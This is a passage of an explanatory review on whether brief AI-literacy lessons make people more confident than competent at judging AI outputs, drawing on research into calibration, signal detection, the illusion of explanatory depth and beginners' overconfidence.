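# Partial understanding of AI and overconfidence

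## The claim, and what is needed to test it

AI literacy means knowledge of how artificial intelligence (AI) works and fails, and skill in using and evaluating it. Schools and employers teach it to people who will never build an AI system but who read, use and sometimes have to approve AI output. Much of this teaching is brief, such as a web page, a short video or an hour in class. Many researchers recommend AI literacy as a remedy for over-reliance, which means accepting AI outputs that are wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025) cite several of these researchers in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, then test their own lesson on Estonian school students.

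The claim is that a short or shallow education about AI raises people's confidence in judging its outputs more than it raises their ability to judge them. "Short or shallow" covers anything from a few minutes' reading to a course that explains in outline how a system works but gives little practice in catching its errors. Two older findings from psychology make the claim plausible. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their grasp of how something works until they have to explain it. The other is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low performers overestimate their performance more than high performers do. But a lesson might just as well make people more careful, make them better at spotting errors, or have no effect.

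The answer matters for lay oversight, in which people without technical training check or control AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that human oversight is a common proposal for guarding against the risks of AI in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. An overseer who feels competent but misses errors does not provide that protection. The answer also matters for red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its faults, and for public debate about AI risk. In both, a little knowledge could lead people to stop looking too soon.

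### Confidence in what?

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three attitudes, and a lesson could change one of them without touching the others.

Felt understanding is confidence in one's own knowledge of AI. Puppart and Aru measured it by asking students whether, after reading a text, they believed they were better informed about how ChatGPT works. Tested understanding is how well a person can explain AI, predict what it will do or answer questions about it. The two seem to be surprisingly weakly related. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test of it, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This figure is not an estimate for people in general, because all three studies came from one research programme and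 used the same family of self-rating questionnaires, and the largest has an unresolved inconsistency in its reported statistics. It is still a good reason not to use self-ratings in place of test scores.

The claim is about a person's confidence in their own verdict on a particular output. A reader decides whether an answer is right or wrong and says how sure they are.

Confidence in the AI is a belief about how likely the system is to be right. It can be low when a reader's confidence in their own verdict is high. For example, someone who is certain that a chatbot has invented a court case has no confidence in the answer but is fully confident in rejecting it. A lesson about invented sources should lower trust in the AI, but it may also make readers surer of all their verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

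*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. For each task, respondents separately rated their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Averaging the ratings into a single "confidence" score might have hidden both patterns. Because the survey relied on self-report, it cannot show whether respondents who were confident in their ability to evaluate AI output actually evaluated it well.

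People's confidence in AI and in themselves can also rise together. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip and randomly chose who would see an AI-written plan. Seeing the plan raised both kinds of confidence. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and participants who relied on the advice tended not to notice.

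### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right on about 70% of them (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of judgements that are correct.

Discrimination is the ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, whatever the general level of trust. Good calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose a reader knows that a system errs one time in five, and so gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. That reader is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for the confidence that large language models (the systems behind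 chatbots) attach to their own answers. It reports that, with discrimination at a level typical of published results, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers. Similarly, a human reader who becomes warier without becoming more discerning avoids more errors only by also rejecting more correct answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and discrimination in 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers measured calibration by sorting these estimates into bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher estimate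 than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on discrimination. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

In a further experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, but the result is about the readers. It resembles the claim in that more information raised confidence without improving judgment, though the information was a longer explanation rather than a lesson. However, the experiment measured participants' confidence in the AI, and nobody had been taught anything about how AI works.

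People who cannot reliably tell right AI outputs from wrong ones can accept a wrong output (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured these errors directly, and argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements. Someone who accepts every output from a mostly accurate system will look like they use it well, even if they never judge whether an output is right.

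### A worked example

These quantities can diverge, as an invented example shows. An AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reader accepts or rejects each one, then takes a lesson about AI and does the same with a comparable set. A verdict is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The reader reports 90% confidence both times.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
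|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 76 + 8 = 84 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | 8 points |

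The discrimination index d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a way to study oversight, on the ground that oversight cannot work unless people reliably detect errors. The formula is

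d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and one of 84% gives about 1. Before the lesson the reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so d′ = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. After it the rates are 87.5% and 40%, so d′ = 1.15 − (−0.25) = 1.40.

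We can picture each answer as more or less convincing to the reader, with right and wrong answers each forming a bell curve on that scale. Right answers tend to be more convincing, but the curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. The reader accepts any answer above some threshold. In the example, the lesson raised the threshold but did not move the curves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a different method to make a similar distinction between how often a person follows the AI and how well that person can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

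The reader gets fewer verdicts right after the lesson because right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a higher threshold catches four more errors but also rejects six more good answers. With this AI, someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 80 without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, only four short of the reader before the lesson. Whether the change is a loss depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one, the reader is more useful after the lesson, despite the lower score. That seems likely for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation.

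Meanwhile the reader has become more cautious, but overconfidence has gone up from 6 points to 8. Both can rise together because caution concerns how readily the reader accepts what the AI offers, while overconfidence concerns how sure the reader is of the verdict, even when the verdict is a rejection. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that found a similar pattern: participants who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI, turning down advice they should have taken.

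Strictly, though, the example does not fit the claim. The lesson did not raise the reader's confidence or change their discrimination. The gap widened only because the new threshold suits a mostly accurate AI less well. The claim would have described the result exactly if stated confidence had risen from 90% to 95% while d′ stayed at 1.4. A researcher who had only the overconfidence scores could not tell these cases apart.

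The result also depends on when the researcher asks about confidence. Suppose the researcher had asked only when the reader accepted an answer. Before the lesson, 76 of the 88 accepted answers (86%) were right; after it, 70 of 78 (90%) were. The reader would have seemed slightly overconfident at first and almost perfectly calibrated afterwards, so the lesson would have looked like a success.

Real readers may discriminate much less well than this invented one. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. By the formula above, those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4. This figure covers only disagreements, which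 are presumably the harder cases, so it is not strictly comparable with the invented reader's 1.4. Still, a d′ this low leaves plenty of room for a lesson to improve discrimination, and for people who feel sure of such verdicts to be overconfident.

### What a decisive study needs

To settle the claim, a study would need to randomly assign participants to a lesson, test their knowledge, have them judge a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, and ask them to rate their confidence in each judgment.

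Random assignment is necessary because people who seek out a course on AI differ from those who do not, quite possibly in how confident they already were. The comparison group should read or watch something of similar length, so that any difference is not due to the effort of studying.

The knowledge test shows whether the lesson taught anything. Without it, we could not tell whether a lesson that changed nobody's behaviour had failed as a remedy or had not been learned. Verí's figures suggest why a self-rating cannot replace the test, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats belief about one's skill as a different construct from the skill. It also distinguishes knowing that models make things up from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure, so the knowledge test cannot replace the judging of outputs either. *Teaching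 Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of middle-school lessons, likewise recommends behavioural measures alongside self-reports.

Participants must judge both right and wrong outputs because calculating d′ requires an acceptance rate for each. If every output in a study is wrong, a lesson that teaches people to distrust every output will appear to work. Participants should also rate their confidence as a percentage after every verdict, whether they accept or reject the output, so that a researcher can subtract the percentage of correct verdicts from their average confidence.

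Puppart and Aru came close to this design. They randomly assigned students to read either a fuller text about ChatGPT or a brief general introduction, then gave them eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four correct and four incorrect, and asked for a confidence rating after each. But they asked students how much better informed they felt instead of testing what they knew. Students rated their confidence by marking, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that their answer was correct. These ratings can show whether one group felt surer than the other, but they cannot be converted into an overconfidence score in points. The sample was only 36 students, and each student saw only four incorrect recommendations, so accepting one raised a student's over-reliance rate by 25 percentage points.

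## Experiments on how deeply people can explain things

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. It is probably the best psychological reason to expect a short lesson about AI to leave people overconfident, because an outline of a chatbot could make them feel they know how it works without giving them much of that knowledge. The classic experiments concern zippers, helicopters and tax policy rather than AI.

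### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a 1-to-7 rating scale. Wilson explains in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that the training used a crossbow as its example, with pictures of what poor, middling and thorough explanations would look like. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers.

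In *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants next wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They then answered a diagnostic question that required understanding the mechanism. For a helicopter, this might be how the pilot goes from hovering to flying forwards. Then they read an expert's account. They rated their understanding again after writing, and again after the question and the expert account. Writing shows people how much they can explain unaided, the question shows whether they can use that knowledge, and the expert account gives them a full answer to compare with their own.

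Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. This drop might reflect general overconfidence, so Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Wilson, ratings for these fell little or not at all.

Knowledge about AI includes facts, procedures and mechanisms. People may judge fairly well how much they know about facts, such as which company makes ChatGPT, and procedures, such as how to write a good prompt. They overrate themselves most on mechanisms, such as why a chatbot invents a source. Understanding that mechanism would also help them guess when the chatbot will do it again.

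Later studies have replicated the basic finding. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Other researchers have found it for economic issues and public policies, and *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field* (Zeveney and Marsh) applied the method to mental disorders.

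### Why people overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of people's overconfidence in how well they can explain things. They were not writing about chatbots, so applying these causes to AI is conjecture, but each could lead someone who has learned that a chatbot "is a neural network trained to predict the next word" to overestimate how well they understand it.

People mistake what they can see for what they remember. Someone holding a zipper can work out much of how it works by looking at it, and may come to feel that they knew it all along. A chatbot's words appear on the screen one after another, and the reader may feel they are watching the mechanism when they are watching its output. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of explanatory depth most robust for things with visible mechanisms, and a chatbot has hardly any, so this cause may matter less for AI than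 for zippers. A lesson that shows a diagram of a network could bring the problem back, because learners can follow the arrows while looking at the diagram but may find an hour later that they cannot redraw it.

People also mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts, or knowing what it does, for knowing how it works. Someone can use "neural network" and "trained" correctly without being able to say what the network consists of or what training changes in it. "Predict the next word" describes what the system does but not how. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* traces some of the confusion to English. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A student who told Puppart and Aru that they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works may have meant only that they now knew how to use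 it.

People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, but an explanation has no obvious end point. Someone told that a chatbot predicts the next word cannot tell from that statement how much is missing. A more detailed explanation is that a neural network turns the words so far into numbers and combines them with other numbers set by training. This still does not explain why the chatbot cites a real court case in one answer and an invented one in the next. A lawyer checking a chatbot's citations needs to understand enough to know when invented ones are likely, but may feel just as satisfied with an explanation that stops two levels earlier.

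Lastly, people get little practice in explaining mechanisms from start to finish. They often tell stories and give directions, and their listeners interrupt when a piece is missing. But someone who repeats the sentence about next-word prediction will probably get a nod, and so has had few chances to learn from failure how incomplete their explanation is.

Later researchers have also proposed that people cannot easily separate what they know from what others know. Wilson describes an experiment in which Sloman and Rabb presented made-up phenomena to participants. Participants rated their own understanding higher after being told that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. People who assume that engineers can explain a chatbot's answers might likewise overestimate their own understanding of those answers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests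 that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, having access to a chatbot that can explain how chatbots work could add to people's sense that they understand chatbots, even before they ask it.

Social pressure may also lead people to overestimate their understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) cite work showing that people overestimate more when a subject seems desirable to know about, such as inflation compared with the stock market. AI is presumably such a subject now.

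### What explaining reveals

The usual explanation is that ratings fall because explaining exposes particular gaps. For example, a person tries to explain a zipper, finds they cannot say how the slider joins the teeth, and lowers their rating of how well they understand zippers. Earlier work by Wilson and a colleague gives this some support, finding that how far ratings fell depended on how complete people judged their explanation to be and on how many causal links it contained.

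Meyers and colleagues tested the account by having participants rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again, including the five they had not explained. In the first two experiments, all six items were devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (immigration and trade with China). The second and third experiments also had a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

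| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people): item explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| Experiment 1: other items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2 (156 people): item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: other items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2 (172 people): copied text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (119 people): item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
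| Experiment 3: other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Experiment 3 (145 people): copied text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings for the others. On average, those ratings fell even more than the rating for the thing explained, but Meyers and colleagues warn against relying on this difference because the pattern varied from item to item.

The people who copied text also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, their ratings fell about half as much as those of the people who explained something. In the third, they fell nearly as much as ratings for the explained item. So some of the fall comes merely from asking twice. People may take the repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated the first time, or may have had longer to think. Earlier experiments without a copying group may therefore have overstated the effect of explaining. Uneven dropout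 could also have distorted the comparison. The explaining groups ended up smaller than the copying groups, perhaps because less introspective people gave up. But Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater.

Wilson raises another possible explanation for the fall, regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average on a second measurement. This seems a weak explanation. Regression would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it should not change the overall average unless researchers selected the items that people had rated highest, but Meyers and colleagues chose the item to explain at random.

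The idea that explaining reveals specific gaps therefore cannot fully explain the results, since someone who fails to explain a zipper has learned nothing new about snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may hold a separate illusion about each thing, and that one failure makes them humbler about all of them. Alternatively, they suggest, there may be no special illusion, only general overconfidence, which any failure can reduce.

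The evidence does not settle which is right. Körner and colleagues found that giving people a sense of power made them more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion, which suggests that the illusion is different from general overconfidence. But Meyers and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things about as much as explaining harder subjects did. Boiling an egg is easy to explain, so it is hard to see what gap in their understanding the task could have shown them.

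Explaining something can also raise people's ratings of how well they understand it. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works felt they understood speedometers slightly better afterwards and everything else less well. The same happened with snow. Perhaps explaining makes people less confident in their understanding generally, but also shifts their confidence in the topic they explained, depending on how well the explanation went. If so, explaining could still reveal specific gaps, since people who explained something badly would lower their rating of it more than their other ratings.

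Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate all six items on one page, which invites them to compare the items, whereas Rozenblit and Keil had people re-rate each item right after explaining it. In Wilson's own experiment, participants explained six of twelve devices. Wilson predicted that ratings would drop less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they dropped more. How well people explained the devices made no difference to how far the effect spread. In a second experiment, part of the drop lasted a week, even for devices that participants had not seen before, although Meyers and colleagues had guessed that the effect would be short-lived.

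People can lower their ratings in general without getting better at judging what they know. This resembles the raised threshold in the worked example of the reader and the 100 answers. Someone who knows a lot about snow, but lowers their rating for it because they found zippers hard to explain, now rates their knowledge of snow less accurately. Likewise, a teacher who asks students to explain how a chatbot works may end up with humbler students who still cannot say which parts they have misunderstood.

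### Whether humbler people act differently

If people hold strong opinions because they overestimate their understanding, correcting the overestimate should soften those opinions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated their understanding of all six policies and then explained how two of them would work. Their average rating of their understanding of those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

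Their opinions also became less extreme on average. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity from 0 to 3, as the distance from the middle of a scale running from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, so another group gave their position only after explaining. That group's average extremity was 1.19.

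A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons reduced people's sense of understanding less than explaining did, and it did not change their opinions. This makes sense, because people can base a reason on a value or a feeling without knowing how the policy works. In a third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

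Other researchers could not reproduce the effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again felt they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) ran a larger study, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists both papers as failed replications and quotes Walker and colleagues' finding that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

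The larger and later studies deserve more weight. The original effect was small, and two independent teams failed to find it. *I Know That I Know Nothing*, by Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, tested a related idea with 296 people. The hypothesis was that showing people they understand less than they think would weaken the link between seeing a group's views as unlike their own and being prejudiced against it. The results did not support this.

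Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who had failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more in response to professional economists than to random members of the public. People who had not had to explain anything showed no such preference. If that holds up, trying to explain an issue may make people more willing to listen to experts, even though it does not moderate their politics. This could help people checking AI output if feeling less sure leads them to ask a specialist, but they might defer to the chatbot instead.

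### From zippers to lessons about AI

These experiments show that people's ratings of how well they understand a mechanism fall after they try to explain it, and fall more than they would from being asked twice. They don't show how much people overrated themselves at the start. Fernbach and colleagues and Meyers and colleagues left out the diagnostic question, so they could compare self-ratings only with each other, not with a test score. The second rating is probably more accurate, but people's ratings for snow dropped after they failed to explain a zipper, which is a reason not to assume so. There is also no way to convert a rating of 4 out of 7 into an overconfidence score.

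The experiments also cannot show that teaching causes overconfidence, because the researchers gave no lesson before the first rating. Participants relied on what they had already picked up about zippers. To test the effect of teaching, a researcher would have to give an outline lesson to a random half of the participants, then have everyone rate their understanding, write an explanation and answer diagnostic questions. If the lesson raised the first rating but not the quality of the answers, it would have created an illusion of understanding, but if it raised both, people would have learned something and noticed. Researchers have since asked people to rate their understanding of algorithms and explain them, but that alone does not show what a lesson does.

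The failed replications suggest that the link between felt understanding and bad decisions is even weaker. It may be especially weak for people who check AI output, because they seldom need to explain how the AI works. A pharmacist who knows about drugs can spot a wrong dose without knowing what a neural network is. Overrating their understanding of AI would do harm if it led the pharmacist to check fewer doses or trust their own judgment too much.

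## Experiments on beginners and readers of popular science

The zipper and policy experiments involved no teaching, but other researchers have measured confidence as people learn about topics such as invented diseases, satellite navigation and natural selection. In several of these experiments, confidence grew faster than skill, but in one careful set it rose in step with knowledge. Comparing them may show which kinds of lesson are likely to cause overconfidence.

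### Theories built on a few cases

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports four studies in which people learned tasks such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The diseases were fictitious, so everyone began as a novice. *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (Hot Air, 2022), an article Dunning co-wrote, describes the procedure. Participants judged whether each hypothetical patient was healthy or sick, and learned after every case whether they were right. The symptoms were imperfect clues, so even someone using the best possible rule would have got some cases wrong.

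Participants were cautious at first, estimating their accuracy at 50% when it was about 55%, according to Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*. After a few cases their confidence surged, while their accuracy improved only gradually. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge the "beginner's bubble". Confidence then levelled off for a time while accuracy kept rising slowly, and later confidence began to rise again.

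Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble in beginners' confidence to bold, error-filled theories that participants formed after very little experience. Suppose 60% of patients with a rash are sick. The first three patients with a rash will all be sick about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22), and a beginner may then conclude that a rash always means sickness. Later patients contradict this theory, which would explain why confidence stops rising for a while. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent two book titles could form a theory about its errors just as quickly.

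Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, studied a double-or-quits game that became harder as it went on. On average, players became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

Sanchez and Dunning also looked for the bubble outside the laboratory, in two studies of financial knowledge. Self-ratings of financial literacy surged among young adults, levelled off among older people and rose again in late adulthood. Actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily throughout. This is weaker evidence than the diagnosis task, because it compares people of different ages, who also grew up with different banks, pensions and schooling. The pattern also doesn't seem to hold for overconfidence in general. Prims and Moore (2017) found little evidence in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* that people's overestimation of their own performance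 varies with age.

### What a short lesson does

The zombie-disease participants learned by trial and error. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) tested the effect of giving people the information directly. They randomly assigned 86 students at an American women's college to one of three groups. One group received no medical information, another studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes, and the third kept the same sheet throughout the task. The students then diagnosed hypothetical patients, choosing among four diseases and rating their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. They did this three times for each patient, as more symptoms appeared.

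Averaged over the three stages, the students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were overconfident by 33 percentage points, compared with 16 points for those with no information and 6 for those who kept the sheet. But the five-minute group also got fewer diagnoses right than the group with no information, by 9 points, so more than half of the 17-point difference in overconfidence between these two groups came from worse answers and the rest from greater confidence. Perhaps a half-remembered list of symptoms misled people who would have done better with common sense.

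In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed new patients and could ask for more symptoms before giving a final diagnosis. Accuracy now barely differed between the groups, yet the five-minute group was still 12 points more overconfident than the group with no information. After their first diagnosis, students in the five-minute group asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

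This finding is close to the claim about AI lessons, since a few minutes' study raised confidence without improving judgement and led people to check less. However, the sample was small, and Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis also seems to have treated each student's repeated answers almost as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The students who kept the sheet were well calibrated, but this is little evidence about the effects of longer teaching, because they had open notes and may not have known more.

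In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) tested for false confidence by asking people how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them made up. In earlier research, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, people who thought they knew a lot about finance were the most likely to claim knowledge of made-up financial terms. Self-proclaimed experts claimed more of this knowledge than other participants even when the researchers warned everyone that some terms would be fake.

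Atir and Dunning found that an introductory finance class increased students' claims to know bogus terms, relative to a control class. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, which was still present two years later. Because students choose their classes, the researchers also ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of bogus GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers adjusted for test scores.

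The training seems to have made people feel more expert and given them an outline into which they could fit things they had never heard of. Someone who has learned that a GPS receiver compares signals from several satellites can think of a sensible meaning for "signal braiding", a term invented for this example. Someone without the training would have no idea what it might mean and would be more likely to admit it.

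Other introductory material has not had this effect. Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, randomly assigned people to read a text of about 1,100 words on either natural selection or comets. In an experiment with 452 people, confidence in their knowledge of natural selection rose by 12 points, on a scale of about 100, among those who read about it and by 1 point among those who read about comets. The natural selection readers also did better on a 24-question test, averaging 12 correct answers against 10, a difference of 8 percentage points.

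Readers were overconfident by 17 points after the natural selection text and by 14 after the comet text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the text's effect ran from about −5 to 8 points, so a modest increase is still possible. Because the confidence score averaged several questions, including how people thought they compared with others, subtracting a test percentage from it measures overconfidence only roughly. The comparison between the groups is more reliable.

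Withall and colleagues also tried to reduce readers' overconfidence. In one experiment, they ended the text with a warning that most non-experts do not understand natural selection well, but this made no clear difference to confidence. In another, everyone took the test before reading, and a random half learned their own score and the average score. Overconfidence fell from 15 points to 4 in that half, and from 18 to 17.5 in the other half. Teachers who want to prevent overconfidence may do better to show students their own mistakes than to tell them the subject is hard.

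These results may be compatible, because the studies tested different things. Withall and colleagues tested people on the subject that their text explained, whereas Atir and Dunning asked about things that the training had left out. Hong and colleagues had students apply a list of symptoms to ambiguous cases. People may have a fair sense of how much they learned of a lesson's contents but overestimate how widely they can apply it. If so, lessons about AI risk making students overconfident. A student who learns why chatbots invent sources will also have to judge answers containing faulty arithmetic, outdated law and errors that no lesson mentioned.

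### Easy texts, videos and jargon

People learn much of their science from articles and videos that aim to be easy to follow. Scharrer and colleagues found in experiments that easy popular-science texts made lay readers more willing to judge a scientific claim without an expert. This is harmful only when the reader judges worse than an expert would, which is often the case on technical questions. Withall and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because they compared texts on different subjects and did not vary how easy the natural selection text was.

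A video can raise confidence even if it teaches nothing. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine having to land a small plane because its pilot was incapacitated. Half of them, chosen at random, first watched a silent video of nearly four minutes that showed pilots landing a plane. The camera was behind the pilots and did not show what their hands were doing, and a retired airline pilot called the video "100% useless" as instruction.

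In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had seen the video rated their confidence in landing without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who had not. For landing as well as a pilot, the averages were 25 and 16. An experienced pilot put the real chance of survival at 10–15%. Both groups agreed that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, so people can know that a task is hard and still become surer that they could do it. However, the comparison group watched nothing, when an unrelated video would have made a better comparison, and the researchers told everyone to answer from gut feeling.

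Explainer videos teach students something, but they may also leave them with an illusion of understanding. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether exercises after a physics video could reduce this illusion. In a study of 244 students, applying the content to new situations reduced it by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with watching the video alone. In a second study, of 175 students, simpler tasks based on recalling the video worked about as well in the long run.

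The comparisons show that exercises help, but not how much of the illusion of understanding the video created. Video may be no more likely than text to create it, since an earlier study by Kulgemeyer and colleagues found that students who got an explanation as text or as video learned similar amounts and were similarly convinced they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer found that students also felt they understood a topic well when an explanation presented common misconceptions as science.

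Technical words can make a bad explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, which only restate what they should explain, such as that crushing candy can produce visible light "because candy is crushed". Other versions added jargon, such as colliding "charged leptons". The jargon raised average satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.8 to 3.5, although people did not find them easier to understand.

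Adding jargon to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made them less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning anything from them. This supports Rozenblit and Keil's suggestion that people mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how it works. "The chatbot invents sources because its neural network hallucinates" may satisfy a reader for the same reason, since "hallucinates" here means little more than "invents things".

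Participants became less satisfied with circular explanations containing jargon after trying to write their own explanation. They became slightly more satisfied with circular explanations without jargon, perhaps because they found they could do no better. A final experiment tested whether people could predict how others would rate the explanations they wrote. Those who had read jargon but did not repeat it in their own explanations were especially poor at this.

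### The peak at middling knowledge

If a little learning raises confidence faster than skill, the most overconfident people may be those who know a moderate amount. Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, looked for this pattern in four large surveys of scientific knowledge from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years.

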